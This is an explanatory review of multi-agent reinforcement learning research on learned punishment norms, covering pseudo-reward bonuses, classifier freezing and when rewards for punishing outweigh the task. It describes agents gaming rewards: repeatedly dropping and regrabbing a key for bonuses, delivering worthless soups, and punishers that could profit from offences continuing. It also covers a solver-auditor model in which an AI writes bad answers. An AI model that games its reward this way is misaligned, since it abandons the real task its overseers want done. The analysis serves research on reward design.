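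Tang and colleagues later tested the method under the name LPOLA, and it earned less than independent learners in three of the games they used.

### Allowing fines only for defection

The instability disappears if agents can fine only defection. An agent then gains 0.5 by defecting but loses 2 if its partner fines it, so cooperating is better as long as the partner fines defection more than a quarter of the time. If an agent ever defected, its partner would profit from fining defection every time, so the agent would do better to cooperate. Both agents therefore cooperate in every equilibrium, and each earns 1. However, when nobody defects, an agent loses nothing if it stops fining defection, so enforcement could gradually lapse until defecting is the better choice again.

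Models of human cooperation have often assumed, without comment, that agents cannot punish cooperators. García and Traulsen (2019) point out in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* that most models of punishment make this assumption. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews a model of a public goods game with voluntary participation, in which letting agents punish cooperators returned cooperation to about its level without any punishment.

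Experiments with people also suggest that the restriction matters most when punishing is profitable. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave one participant $20 to keep or split equally with a second, and let a third take money from the first. In one experiment, they paid some punishers a 5-cent bonus each time they punished. Paid punishers punished 72 per cent of selfish choices, compared with 51 per cent for unpaid punishers. But they also punished 23 per cent of equal splits, compared with 8 per cent for unpaid punishers. Participants shared less often when they faced a paid punisher.

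However, this drop began before participants had experienced any punishment from paid punishers, so it was not simply a response to unfair fines. Alam and Rai argue that payment makes a punisher's motives harder to read. A Q-learner does not infer its partner's motives and changes its behaviour only after it receives a reward or a fine. The human result therefore parallels the penalty game but does not predict how learning agents will behave in it.

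In another experiment, Alam and Rai told some participants that the punisher could take money only from people who kept everything. Those participants shared more whether or not the punisher was paid, but the increase was larger with a paid punisher.

A designer can easily impose such a rule in a game with two actions, one of which is defined as defection. This is much harder when agents move around a grid and harm each other through long sequences of steps, because no single action is always harmful. The designer must then decide what counts as an offence or have the agents learn it.

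## What happens when agents are rewarded for punishing as their group does?

In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, which Du and colleagues call the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), agents learn what counts as an offence from their group. Each agent learns to predict which situations lead others in its group to punish, and it earns a bonus for punishing in those situations. In both games tested, groups with the bonus earned more environment reward than groups without it, so the bonus did not displace the task. However, partway through training, Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the agents from updating what they counted as an offence. When they left this step out in one of the games, most of the gain did not last.

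### A public record of punishment

Many methods for getting learning agents to cooperate require each agent to see the others' rewards. For example, the inequity aversion method of Hughes and colleagues requires this because an agent can only dislike being behind if it knows what the others have earned. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that sharing rewards is often impractical. Companies with competing self-driving cars may want to keep their reward functions private, and human drivers have no reward signal to share. But anyone nearby can hear one driver punish another by honking. The agents in this design therefore share information about punishment, while each trains its own network on its own rewards.

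Agents punish by firing a beam, which the researchers call zapping. Whenever another agent is within range and the beam is ready, an agent has an opportunity to punish. Each opportunity adds an entry to a record that every agent can use:

$$(i, j, c, z).$$

Here $i$ is the agent with the opportunity to zap, $j$ is the possible target, $c$ is what agent $i$ could see just before it acted, and $z$ is 1 if agent $i$ zapped and 0 otherwise. The researchers treat a zap as disapproval and anything else as approval, so an agent that ignores a free-rider because it is busy eating counts as approving of free-riding. Agents must also share what they saw at each opportunity, so the record contains more information than a car horn conveys.

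### Learning what the group punishes

Each agent uses this record to train a private classifier, a neural network $\Psi_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$. Given a view $c$, the classifier estimates the probability that a member of the group would zap in that situation. It receives a single frame and has no memory of earlier ones.

Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The main text of the paper gives the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, averaged over all $M$ entries:

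$$L_\phi = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[z\log\Psi_\phi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi_\phi(c)\big)\Big].$$

The appendix describes a different calculation. A batch of data covers 100 steps and 16 agents, with up to 1,600 opportunities. From these, the algorithm randomly picks $P = 32$ opportunities that led to a zap and $P' = 1{,}024$ that did not. It averages the two groups separately and adds the results:

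$$L_{\text{class}} = -\lambda\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_i + \frac{1}{P'}\sum_{i=1}^{P'}\log(1-p_i)\right).$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the classifier's output for opportunity $i$, and $\lambda = 0.01$ controls how fast the classifier learns. The paper omits the minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimizing the printed version would make the predictions as wrong as possible. The experiments probably used the balanced loss, since the final settings list the same two sample sizes.

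The choice between these formulas affects which punishments earn a bonus. Under the plain average, a well-trained classifier's output is the actual rate of zapping in a situation, so it reaches 0.5 only if agents zap there at least half the time. Under the balanced loss, zaps as a whole carry as much weight as non-zaps, however rare zaps are, so the output reaches 0.5 wherever agents zap at least as often as they do on average. This difference follows from the two formulas, though Vinitsky and colleagues do not point it out.

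Suppose that a quarter of opportunities involve a free-rider and the rest involve an agent that has been working. Agents zap free-riders 10 per cent of the time and workers 2 per cent of the time, for an average of 4 per cent. An ideal classifier would give these outputs:

| Possible target | Actual rate of zapping | Output with plain average | Output with balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 10% | 0.10 | 0.73 |
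| Worker | 2% | 0.02 | 0.33 |

With the plain average, the classifier would predict that the group punishes nobody, and any agent that zapped would lose reward. Agents trained with the balanced loss would instead earn a bonus for zapping free-riders, even though the group lets nine out of ten go unpunished. A small difference in how agents treat free-riders and workers is therefore enough to create this bonus.

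### The bonus and what the agent maximises

Let $o_t$ be what an agent sees at step $t$ and $a_t$ its action. The pseudo-reward $\Omega_\phi$ is 0 whenever the agent does something other than zap, so it loses nothing for failing to punish. For a zap, the amount depends on the classifier's prediction:

$$\Omega_\phi(o_t,a_t)=
\begin{cases}
+\alpha, & \Psi_\phi(o_t)\ge 0.5,\\
-\beta, & \Psi_\phi(o_t)< 0.5.
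\end{cases}$$

As written, the formula also covers shots that miss, but the appendix defines both amounts for a successful zap, so an agent would not earn a bonus by firing at empty ground.

In most of the experiments $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$, so an agent that ignored the classifier would have to match its prediction two times in three to break even. But the agent's policy network receives the prediction as a yes-or-no input, so the agent can learn to zap only when it will earn the bonus. The researchers block the policy's training from changing the classifier directly, so that an agent cannot adjust its own classifier to approve more zaps. It can still influence the classifier by zapping, because its zaps enter the public record.

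Each agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its environment reward and the pseudo-reward:

$$V_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)+\Omega_\phi\big(o^{(i)}_{t-1},a^{(i)}_{t-1}\big)\Big)\right],$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. Any points the agent loses when others zap it are part of $r_i$. The bonus arrives one step after the zap, so an agent does not have to wait for its target to reform before it gains anything by punishing.

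### Two games in which agents must agree on the work

The agents in these games face a free-rider problem, as in Cleanup, but they also have to agree on which work to do, which Vinitsky and colleagues call the start-up problem. An agent that works towards one goal while its neighbour works towards another may achieve no more than an agent that does nothing.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster berries of that colour grow. Agents can replant a berry in another colour, but this takes time away from eating. Some agents get 2 points for a red berry and the rest get 2 for a green one, while all other berries give them 1 point. All agents gain when one colour dominates the field, but the best colour differs between the two groups.

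If the growth rate is proportional to a colour's share, berries in a field of one colour grow three times as fast as in an even mix of three. A field that is half one colour and a quarter each of the others would produce only about an eighth more than the even mix. Groups therefore have to make well over half the field one colour to gain much.

Clean Up with Startup Problem has fewer agents and two types of pollution. Apples, worth 1 point each, grow well only if one type is much more common than the other. Cleaning both types equally leaves agents no better off than not cleaning at all. Cleaned ground stays clean for a while and can then become polluted again, so agents have to keep cleaning.

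Both games make free-riding visible. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey each time it eats a berry. In Clean Up, an agent turns grey after eating 21 apples in a row without cleaning. The researchers added this allowance so that agents could eat a few apples without immediately looking like free-riders. Because a single frame shows whether a nearby agent is grey, the classifier doesn't need a memory. Classification would be much harder in a game where agents looked the same whether or not they had worked.

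The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If the target is zapped again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and disappears from the game for 25 steps. Otherwise the mark fades. The beam covers an area three squares wide and three deep, and an agent can do nothing else on the step when it fires.

In these games, a selfish agent may have a reason to zap even without a bonus, since a frozen rival cannot eat. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, by contrast, an agent without a bounty could only lose points by using the beam.

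### More food, and not always more punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups with the classifier and 20 without it in Allelopathic Harvest, and 10 of each in Clean Up. The groups without the classifier used the same learning algorithm and could also zap. They tuned the classifier and the bonus but kept the learning algorithm's settings from earlier work.

In both games, the groups with the bonus had a higher collective return. This return excludes the pseudo-reward but includes the 10 points an agent loses when it is zapped a second time. The groups also coordinated better. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour made up more than half of the field on average during the second half of an episode. In Clean Up, the agents left one type of pollution much more common than the other.

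Agents in Allelopathic Harvest zapped about as often with the bonus as without it, which suggests that the bonus changed whom they punished more than how often. In Clean Up they zapped more often, but the group's return went up. The extra apples must have been worth more than the additional fines and the time agents lost by firing or being frozen.

The researchers estimated the probability that an agent of each colour would be zapped, since a colour can attract many zaps just by being common. With the classifier, grey agents in Allelopathic Harvest faced a clearly higher risk than agents of the dominant colour early in training. In Clean Up the difference was noisier and appeared later. The classifier had an even stronger effect on the risk for agents that worked against the group's direction by supporting the second most common colour instead of the dominant one.

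Most groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled during the first 100 million steps of training. After that, one group returned to free-riding and a few changed their mix of berries slightly.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. An all-blue field is worse than an all-red one for the agents that like red, and no better for those that like green. It may still be much better than no agreement. If berries grow three times as fast in an all-blue field as in an even mix, and agents eat whatever ripens, each agent earns more than twice as much. A group can therefore raise its return by enforcing a norm, even when another norm would be better for some members and worse for none.

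The bonus may not be the only cause of these gains. Agents that received it also got the classifier's prediction as an input to their policy, and the researchers did not train any agents with the prediction alone. Knowing what the group punishes could help an agent even if it earned nothing for joining in. This knowledge seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the prediction is about when to zap others, not when the agent itself is about to be zapped, but only a separate test could rule that out.

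### How a norm takes hold

Du and colleagues call this process a "runaway bandwagon effect". Suppose that agents happen to zap grey agents slightly more than others early in training. The classifiers learn this difference, and agents then receive a bonus for zapping grey agents and a penalty for zapping the rest. They start to zap grey agents more and the rest less, which makes the difference in the record larger and easier to learn. Because every classifier trains on the same record, the agents also come to agree on whom to zap.

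The classifiers' accuracy fits this description. Vinitsky and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of zaps and the share of non-zaps that a classifier predicts correctly. If agents zap at 4 per cent of opportunities, a classifier that never predicts a zap is right 96 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. The trained classifiers' balanced accuracy quickly rose well above 50 per cent, and it levelled off sooner when the bonus was switched on. The researchers infer that the early pattern of zapping was simple, perhaps "zap when competing over berries" or zap agents of a certain colour.

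This process has no check on whether a norm is good for the group, so an early habit of zapping workers could grow in the same way. The groups still mostly ended up with useful norms, and Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for this. One possibility is that free-riders spend more time among the fruit, where other agents already have a selfish reason to zap them. In that case, the layout of these games would steer early punishment toward free-riders, which helps the group. The researchers acknowledge that in other games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

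They also acknowledge that the loss does not require a classifier to put some behaviour in each category, so the classifier could come to label all behaviour as approved or all of it as disapproved. When Tang and colleagues later ran CNM in a two-player game, both agents ended up punishing every action, perhaps because each punishment trained the classifiers to predict more punishment.

### The size of the bonus

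The researchers chose the size of the bonus separately for each game after a short, informal search.

| | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with Startup Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for one berry or apple | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Bonus for an approved zap, $\alpha$ | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for any other zap, $\beta$ | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Other pairs they tried ($\alpha$, $\beta$) | (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.6) | (1.2, 2.4) |

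In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent must make five approved zaps to earn as much as it does from one ordinary berry, or ten to match a berry of its favourite colour. In Clean Up, one approved zap earns as much as an apple. Agents zapped more often with the bonus than without it only in Clean Up, where the bonus is larger. We would expect this if a larger bonus draws agents towards punishing, but the games differ in too many other ways to establish the cause.

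In both games, the researchers chose the smallest pair they had tried. The appendix does not report how the larger pairs performed, so the results show that a bonus of this size need not displace the task, but not how far a designer could raise it before it did.

### Weaker penalties and private punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues used Clean Up to test which parts of the design mattered, because it had fewer agents and so ran faster. They trained 10 groups for each change to the design.

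In one test, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.9. An agent that zapped against the classifier's prediction then lost less than the value of an apple, so it could still gain overall if the zap won it an extra apple. The collective return fell slightly but remained higher than without a classifier. The test mainly shows the effect of a smaller penalty, since the penalty fell by more than half and the bonus only from 1.0 to 0.9. The result suggests that the design does not need a penalty twice as large as the bonus, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a larger bonus.

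In another test, each agent learned only from the zaps it received. The researchers gave it the view of the agent that had zapped it, as if it could imagine how it had looked to that agent. These groups again did better than groups with no classifier, but not as well as groups with a public record. Each agent had far fewer examples, so its classifier learned more slowly and less accurately. Agents that learn from separate experience also have less reason to agree, which should weaken the bandwagon.

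### Freezing the classifier

In the main experiments, the researchers froze the classifier after a fixed number of steps by setting its learning rate to zero. The agents kept learning, but the situations that earned them a bonus no longer changed. When the researchers let the classifier keep learning in Clean Up, the collective return rose sharply and then quickly declined.

They offer two possible explanations. Agents stop free-riding early in training, within about the first 100 million steps. If they do not reduce their zapping just as quickly, some of it will hit agents that are cooperating, if only because agents still try actions at random. The classifier then learns that the group punishes cooperation. Alternatively, once free-riders become rare, the classifier receives few examples of them and may forget what it had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

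The balanced loss would make the first of these problems worse, because zaps make up half of the loss however few remain. If the remaining zaps are accidents unrelated to what the target was doing, an ideal classifier outputs 0.5 in every situation, which is where the bonus begins. Small classifier errors would then determine whether an agent gains or loses reward for zapping a cooperator. With the plain average, the output would instead fall towards zero as zapping became rare, and the penalty would discourage the remaining zaps. This is a conjecture, since Vinitsky and colleagues did not compare the two losses.

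Some of Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents also kept punishing cooperators once defectors were scarce, but the rules of their game fixed which punishments earned a reward. A CNM agent with an unfrozen classifier can stop identifying the offence correctly and then start earning rewards for mistaken punishments.

The paper gives conflicting figures for when the freeze took place. The appendix gives 100 million steps for Allelopathic Harvest and 50 million for Clean Up. The main text gives 500 million steps for both games in an early version and 50 million for both in a later one. The 500 million figure is probably a misprint, since the training runs shown in the paper last about that long and a freeze at the end would have had no effect.

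The researchers chose when to freeze the classifier by running the game without a freeze and noting when balanced accuracy passed 0.9. They tried only one freezing point in Allelopathic Harvest and two in Clean Up. Freezing the classifier too early would lock in a norm before the group had formed one, and waiting too long might lock in one that had already begun to decay.

After the freeze, the classifiers continued to predict zaps fairly accurately. Vinitsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the norm did not drift much. But agents were still earning a bonus for following the frozen predictions, so this accuracy is to be expected. It does not show whether the norm would survive if the agents could revise it.

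Freezing the classifier also conflicts with some of the reasons for the design. The researchers hope that a record of sanctions would let agents adapt to local customs, such as different driving habits in different cities, and they present fully decentralised learning as suited to agents that never stop learning. An agent with a frozen classifier cannot learn a new custom, and someone outside the group has to decide when the learning should end.

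### A norm that agents cannot ignore

A group norm does not need a bonus if agents have no choice about enforcing it. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) studies individuals on a grid who repeatedly choose a role, such as hunter, forager, cleaner or soldier. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing directly, but the settlement needs cleaners when waste builds up and soldiers when attackers arrive.

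A table of numbers sets how much an individual in each role gives to or takes from a neighbour in each other role. Everyone applies the same table automatically, so an individual cannot leave punishment to others and never has to choose between punishing and working. Taking from a neighbour enriches the punisher, as in Schmid and colleagues' game, but an individual can collect more only by changing its role.

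Yaman and colleagues searched for good norms by making small random changes to the table and keeping those that raised the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each additional rule. In one version of the game with heavy waste, the search produced two rules, under which hunters take 1.45 points from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. Groups with norms from this search earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic learners. The search selects norms that benefit the group, whereas CNM agents strengthen whatever pattern of punishment they start with.

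Tang and colleagues cite this paper as their source for CNM, even though its model has neither a classifier nor a bonus for punishing. They describe CNM as a method that encourages punishment with pseudo-rewards, which fits the design of Vinitsky and colleagues much better. The citation is probably a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about which version they tested.

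## When does the reward for punishing outweigh the task?

CNM agents kept doing the task when they received the bonuses that Vinitsky and colleagues chose. A larger bonus, or the same bonus in a different game, might have led them to neglect it. Punishing can displace the task in three ways. Punishing may earn more per step than the task does. The task may earn more, but agents may fail to learn the task because the reward for punishing comes sooner and more often. Or agents may earn more while offences continue, which gives them a reason not to end the offences. An experiment can show any one of these without the others, and they call for different remedies.

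### Comparing income per step

Suppose an agent eats one apple every 5 steps and each apple is worth 1 point, so it earns 0.2 points per step. Suppose it could instead find, chase and punish a target every 3 steps and earn a bonus each time. With these invented numbers, punishing earns as much as eating apples when the bonus is 0.6 points.

| Bonus per punishment | Income per step from punishing | Income per step from apples |
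|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Vinitsky and colleagues used bonuses of 0.2 and 1.0, but whether punishing was the better choice in their games depends on how fast their agents could eat and zap in practice.

More generally, let $w$ be the agent's income per step from the task, $n$ the number of steps a punishment takes, $b$ the bonus and $c$ any cost to the punisher. Punishing earns more than the task if

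$$b > wn + c.$$

If each punishment in the example also cost 0.5 points, the agent would need a bonus of more than 1.1.

The number of steps varies from one target to the next, so an agent will rarely punish every target or none. If punishing doesn't reduce the agent's own reward, a bonus of 1.0 is worth a detour of up to 5 steps, while a bonus of 0.2 is worth one step at most. An agent with a small bonus may therefore hit only the targets in front of it and otherwise keep eating. Köster and colleagues note that skill also matters. A beginner that needs 10 steps to land a hit needs a bonus of 2.0 to break even. A bonus of 1.0 would be too small at first, but could be enough once the agent has learned to aim.

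Income from the task also depends on what the other agents do. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if everyone stops cleaning. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 per step from apples when the others work but only 0.05 when they punish. The break-even bonus is then 0.6 in a working group and 0.15 in a punishing one. A bonus of 0.2 would be too small to make an agent in a working group switch to punishing, but large enough to keep a group punishing once its members had started. This effect is much weaker in the berry game of Köster and colleagues, where food grows back whether or not anyone works for it.

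If punishing takes no time, as in Schmid and colleagues' penalty game, $n$ is zero and the agent can collect the bonus and still do the task. It then has no income-based reason to neglect the task.

### Allowing for mistakes

Mistakes raise the break-even point. As before, let $\alpha$ be the bonus for an approved punishment and $\beta$ the penalty for a disapproved one, and let $q$ be the share of an agent's punishments that are approved. An agent that punishes indiscriminately gains on average only if

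$$q\alpha - (1-q)\beta > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The threshold is two thirds when the penalty is twice the bonus and one half when they are equal. If we add the cost of punishing and the lost income from the task, it becomes

$$q > \frac{\beta + c + wn}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The 57 per cent threshold in the berry game comes from the same formula, with $\alpha = 35$, $\beta = 0$, $c = 20$ and no allowance for time. The next table applies the formula to the three pairs of values that Vinitsky and colleagues tested in full. The last column again assumes that a punishment takes 3 steps and the task earns 0.2 per step.

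| Bonus and penalty | Approved share needed, ignoring time | Approved share needed, counting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 67% | Never worthwhile |

When time is taken into account, the two larger bonuses require almost the same accuracy. This may be one reason the collective return fell only slightly when Vinitsky and colleagues made the penalty equal to the bonus.

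The penalty matters little once CNM agents have learned to follow their classifiers' predictions. If a classifier approves every punishment, $q$ is 1 and the penalty has no effect, however large it is.

### When a frequent reward drowns out a rare one

Even if the task earns more than punishing, an agent has to discover this from experience. Most agents trained on grid games learn by policy gradients. The algorithm collects a batch of steps, estimates each action's advantage (how much better or worse it turned out than expected), and makes the better actions more likely.

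Suppose an untrained agent finds a task reward of 20 points by chance once every 1,000 steps and earns a punishment bonus of 1 point once every 10 steps. In a batch of 256 steps, it would collect about 26 bonuses, and about 77 per cent of batches would contain no task reward. The agent can learn only about punishing from those batches. As it punishes more, it may also find the task reward less often.

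Many algorithms then normalise the advantages by dividing them by their standard deviation within the batch, which keeps updates similar in size whatever the units of reward. If the only rewards in a batch are bonuses for punishing, this scales up small differences between them, so they change the policy about as much as a large task reward would.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed how normalisation affects a sum of several rewards. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method for training language models that compares several answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the normalised advantage is

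$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the agent learns almost entirely from the more variable one.

Researchers found this effect when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. For one Llama model, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote a simple English sentence instead of Japanese. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gave both a similar influence, and accuracy no longer fell.

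This result supports only part of the argument about punishment, because the theorem concerns how much rewards vary, not how often they occur. In the example above, the rare task reward has a standard deviation of about 0.63 per step, and the frequent bonus only 0.3. The task reward would therefore have more influence over a very large batch. The frequent bonus has more influence in practice only because most batches are too small to include the task reward.

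### An agent that gave up the better reward

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) showed that an extra reward can stop an agent from learning a task that would earn it more. The experiments involve one agent and no punishment, so they are relevant only to how agents learn from two rewards at once. In the main task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes.

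The agent also has three numerical "needs", for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent earns extra reward equal to the fall in the sum of their squares, so it loses reward when the sum rises. Because these gains and losses cancel, the total extra reward in an episode can never exceed the starting sum of 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that uses it without reaching the goal still cannot earn more than 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal with one or two resets that earned at least 1.46 after discounting, so the best policy reaches the goal.

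With the reset action, agents learned to solve the main task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents with the action earned about 0.7 points after discounting, less than half of what was available. Most of their policies stayed close to random, without a fixation on resetting, and in two of the four settings they reset their needs less often than a random agent would. In a second task, agents succeeded in none of 20 runs with the action and all 20 without it. A guarantee about which policy is best, such as those that shaping theorems provide, would not rule out this kind of failure to learn.

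Metoyer suggests that normalised advantages were partly responsible. Each reset is rewarded immediately, while a nearly random agent seldom reaches the goal, so the reset rewards would determine the scale the algorithm uses to weigh the goal reward. This explanation is untested. Agents with the reset action also failed without normalisation, but agents with only the task reward failed in all 20 runs without it too, compared with solving the task in 11 of 20 runs with it.

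Normalisation did affect another failure, in which some agents without a reset action kept dropping the key and picking it up again to earn the reward for grasping. When needs grew at a moderate rate, 9 of 20 agents did this with normalisation and none of 20 did without it. The habit did not benefit the agents. When needs grew faster still, nearly all of them did it and averaged −0.94 points after discounting, because their other needs went unmet.

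Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for each event, with no limit on the total. All 20 agents exploited it even without normalisation, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and collecting 77 points in bonuses. The task was worth at most 1 point, so the size of the bonuses is enough to explain this result. A punishment bonus usually has no cap either, so it could displace the task both by exceeding the task reward and through normalisation.

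Subtracting 0.1 points for each reset led the agent to solve the task again in all 20 runs, while subtracting 0.01 did so in only 3. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would keep resetting under the larger penalty and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses recorded before the tests, including this one.

Another idea was that agents get stuck because they find the extra reward before they find the goal. But starting them in the same room as the goal early in training did not help, as 10 of 20 agents still kept dropping the key, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. A formula that combined the growth of needs, the discount factor and the size of the bonus also failed to predict how many agents would keep dropping the key. These failures are evidence against any simple rule for how large an extra reward must be before it outweighs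 the task.

### Worthless soup

Cooperating agents can fail in a similar way. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained pairs of chefs in the cooking game Overcooked. A delivered soup earns 20 points if it contains three onions and nothing otherwise. The game's built-in bonuses give a chef 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even a worthless one. Pairs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, but none earned the 20 points, and 386 contained a single onion.

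The bonuses for a one-onion soup come to at most 11 points, while a proper soup brings 17 points in bonuses and another 20 on delivery. The chefs delivered fewer than three soups per episode, so they did not make up the difference by working faster.

The effect of the bonuses depended on who received them as well as on their size. When Urgun and Gungor divided the same bonuses equally between the two chefs, pairs earned an average of 65.6 points per episode from the task, equivalent to more than three proper soups, compared with 0.4 when only the chef that acted received each bonus. In this kitchen, one chef has to pass ingredients over a counter to the other, and the built-in bonuses don't reward the chef that passes them.

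Removing the faulty bonus did not help by itself. In one training run, a revised reward penalised chefs for cooking or picking up worthless soup, and they stopped delivering it but delivered nothing else. Pairs trained on the task reward alone also earned nothing, so the bonuses did not displace work these agents would otherwise have done. Agents that pursue a punishment bonus and ignore the task may likewise have been unable to learn the task even without the bonus.

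### When punishers gain from more offences

An agent that earns a bonus for each offence it punishes loses that bonus when offences stop. It does better if they continue whenever the bonus is larger than what it would gain from the offender's reform. In the public goods game described earlier, each other player gains 0.6 points per round when a free-rider starts contributing, so a player that could fine a free-rider every round for a net bonus of 1 point would score higher if the free-riding continued.

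However, regular fines would normally end the free-riding. Suppose each fine takes 0.7 points from the free-rider, which saves 0.4 points per round by not contributing. It will keep free-riding as long as it expects a fine in fewer than four rounds out of seven. A lone punisher that fined it slightly less often than that would earn about $0.57b$ per round, where $b$ is the net bonus per fine. If $b$ is more than 1.05, this is more than the 0.6 points per round the punisher would gain if the free-rider started contributing.

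Such a strategy would be difficult to maintain if other agents could punish too, as in the berry game. The punisher would also have to learn that holding back now leaves more offences to punish later. Independent learners are unlikely to learn this. Agents trained with LOLA, which Tang and colleagues used as a baseline, might be more likely to learn it because they take other agents' learning into account.

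Offences can also persist without any agent encouraging them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analysed a game between a solver, which may give a good or a bad answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to check it. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a bad answer, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good one and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. It gains by checking only if the share of bad answers exceeds

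$$\frac{r_{\text{fp}} + r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}},$$

which is the accuracy threshold from above in different symbols. As long as the solver has something to gain from bad answers and more to lose if the auditor catches it, this is also the share of bad answers in equilibrium. If there were fewer, the auditor would stop checking and the solver would give more bad answers.

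If the auditor gains 1 for a catch and loses 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.1 for each check, 40 per cent of answers are bad in equilibrium. Raising the reward for a catch to 2 reduces this to 24 per cent. A heavier penalty for the solver does not reduce it, because the auditor then checks less often. In this model, a larger reward for catches leads to fewer bad answers, even though the auditor earns nothing when there are none.

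Agarwal and colleagues point out that learners will not generally settle at this equilibrium, and they propose changing the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of a language model, one writing code and the other writing tests to expose its bugs. The share of samples with wrong code fell from 62 to 29 per cent over training with changing rewards, but stayed at about 60 per cent under two fixed sets of rewards. They ran each version only once, and the model trained with changing rewards declined to answer much more often on a separate benchmark. The experiment also did not isolate the auditor's loss of reward as the cause.

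The auditor has this problem because it cannot tell whether an answer is bad before checking it. In the berry game, offenders carry a visible mark, so punishing one still yields a net reward however rare offenders become. When agents comply, the reward from punishing disappears, but this does no harm because they can go back to eating.

Agents can continue to collect the reward for punishing if they can change what they punish, as they can in the penalty game and, until the classifier is frozen, with CNM. Changing targets does not require planning ahead, so independent learners seem more likely to punish a widening range of targets than to deliberately try to keep others offending.

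### What the training data would show

These explanations predict different results, which a designer could look for in training records. No experiment with punishing agents has tested these predictions side by side.

| | Punishing earns more | The task is too hard to learn alongside the bonus | Offences keep the income going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, including bonuses | Higher than an agent would get by doing the task | Lower than an agent would get by doing the task | Falls if offences stop |
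| Course of training | Neglect grows as agents become better at punishing | Agents never learn the task, and results may vary widely between runs | Punishment levels off instead of declining, or spreads to new targets |
| Smaller bonus | Ends the neglect below a calculable threshold | May not help | Weakens the reason to let offences continue |
| Agents that already know the task | Drift away from it | Keep doing it | Keep doing it if punishing takes little time |

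The total reward is the most informative of these. A designer can train one agent to do the task and swap it for one of the punishing agents, leaving the rest of the group unchanged. If the replacement earns less than the agent it replaced, counting bonuses, then punishing was the better choice. If it earns more, the original agent had failed to learn which behaviour would earn it the most reward. The designer could also change how many agents can punish, to find out whether they depend on continuing offences. With more agents competing to punish, each has less to gain by holding back, so offences should become rarer.

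To calculate whether a punishment bonus breaks even with the task, a designer needs to know the size of the bonus, how long a punishment takes and how much reward the task gives in the same time. Tang and colleagues do not report bonus sizes for CNM or LPOLA, so we cannot do this calculation for the games in which those agents did badly.

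## In which experiments did agents neglect the task, and why?

Even without the bonus sizes, Tang and colleagues' experiments (May 2026) are the main evidence that a reward for punishing can displace the task. They trained agents in four games. In the Coin Game, CNM agents learned to punish every action but not to collect coins. In the other three games, LPOLA agents earned less than independent learners with no reward for punishing. Tang and colleagues attribute both failures to the pseudo-rewards, but they did not train either design with smaller pseudo-rewards or none, and some of their results suggest other causes.

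### The four games

The Coin Game has two agents, one red and one blue, on a five-by-five grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares authors with Tang and colleagues' paper, uses this game and the next two and describes the rules more fully. Only one coin is on the map at a time, and when an agent takes it, another immediately appears in a random colour at a random location.

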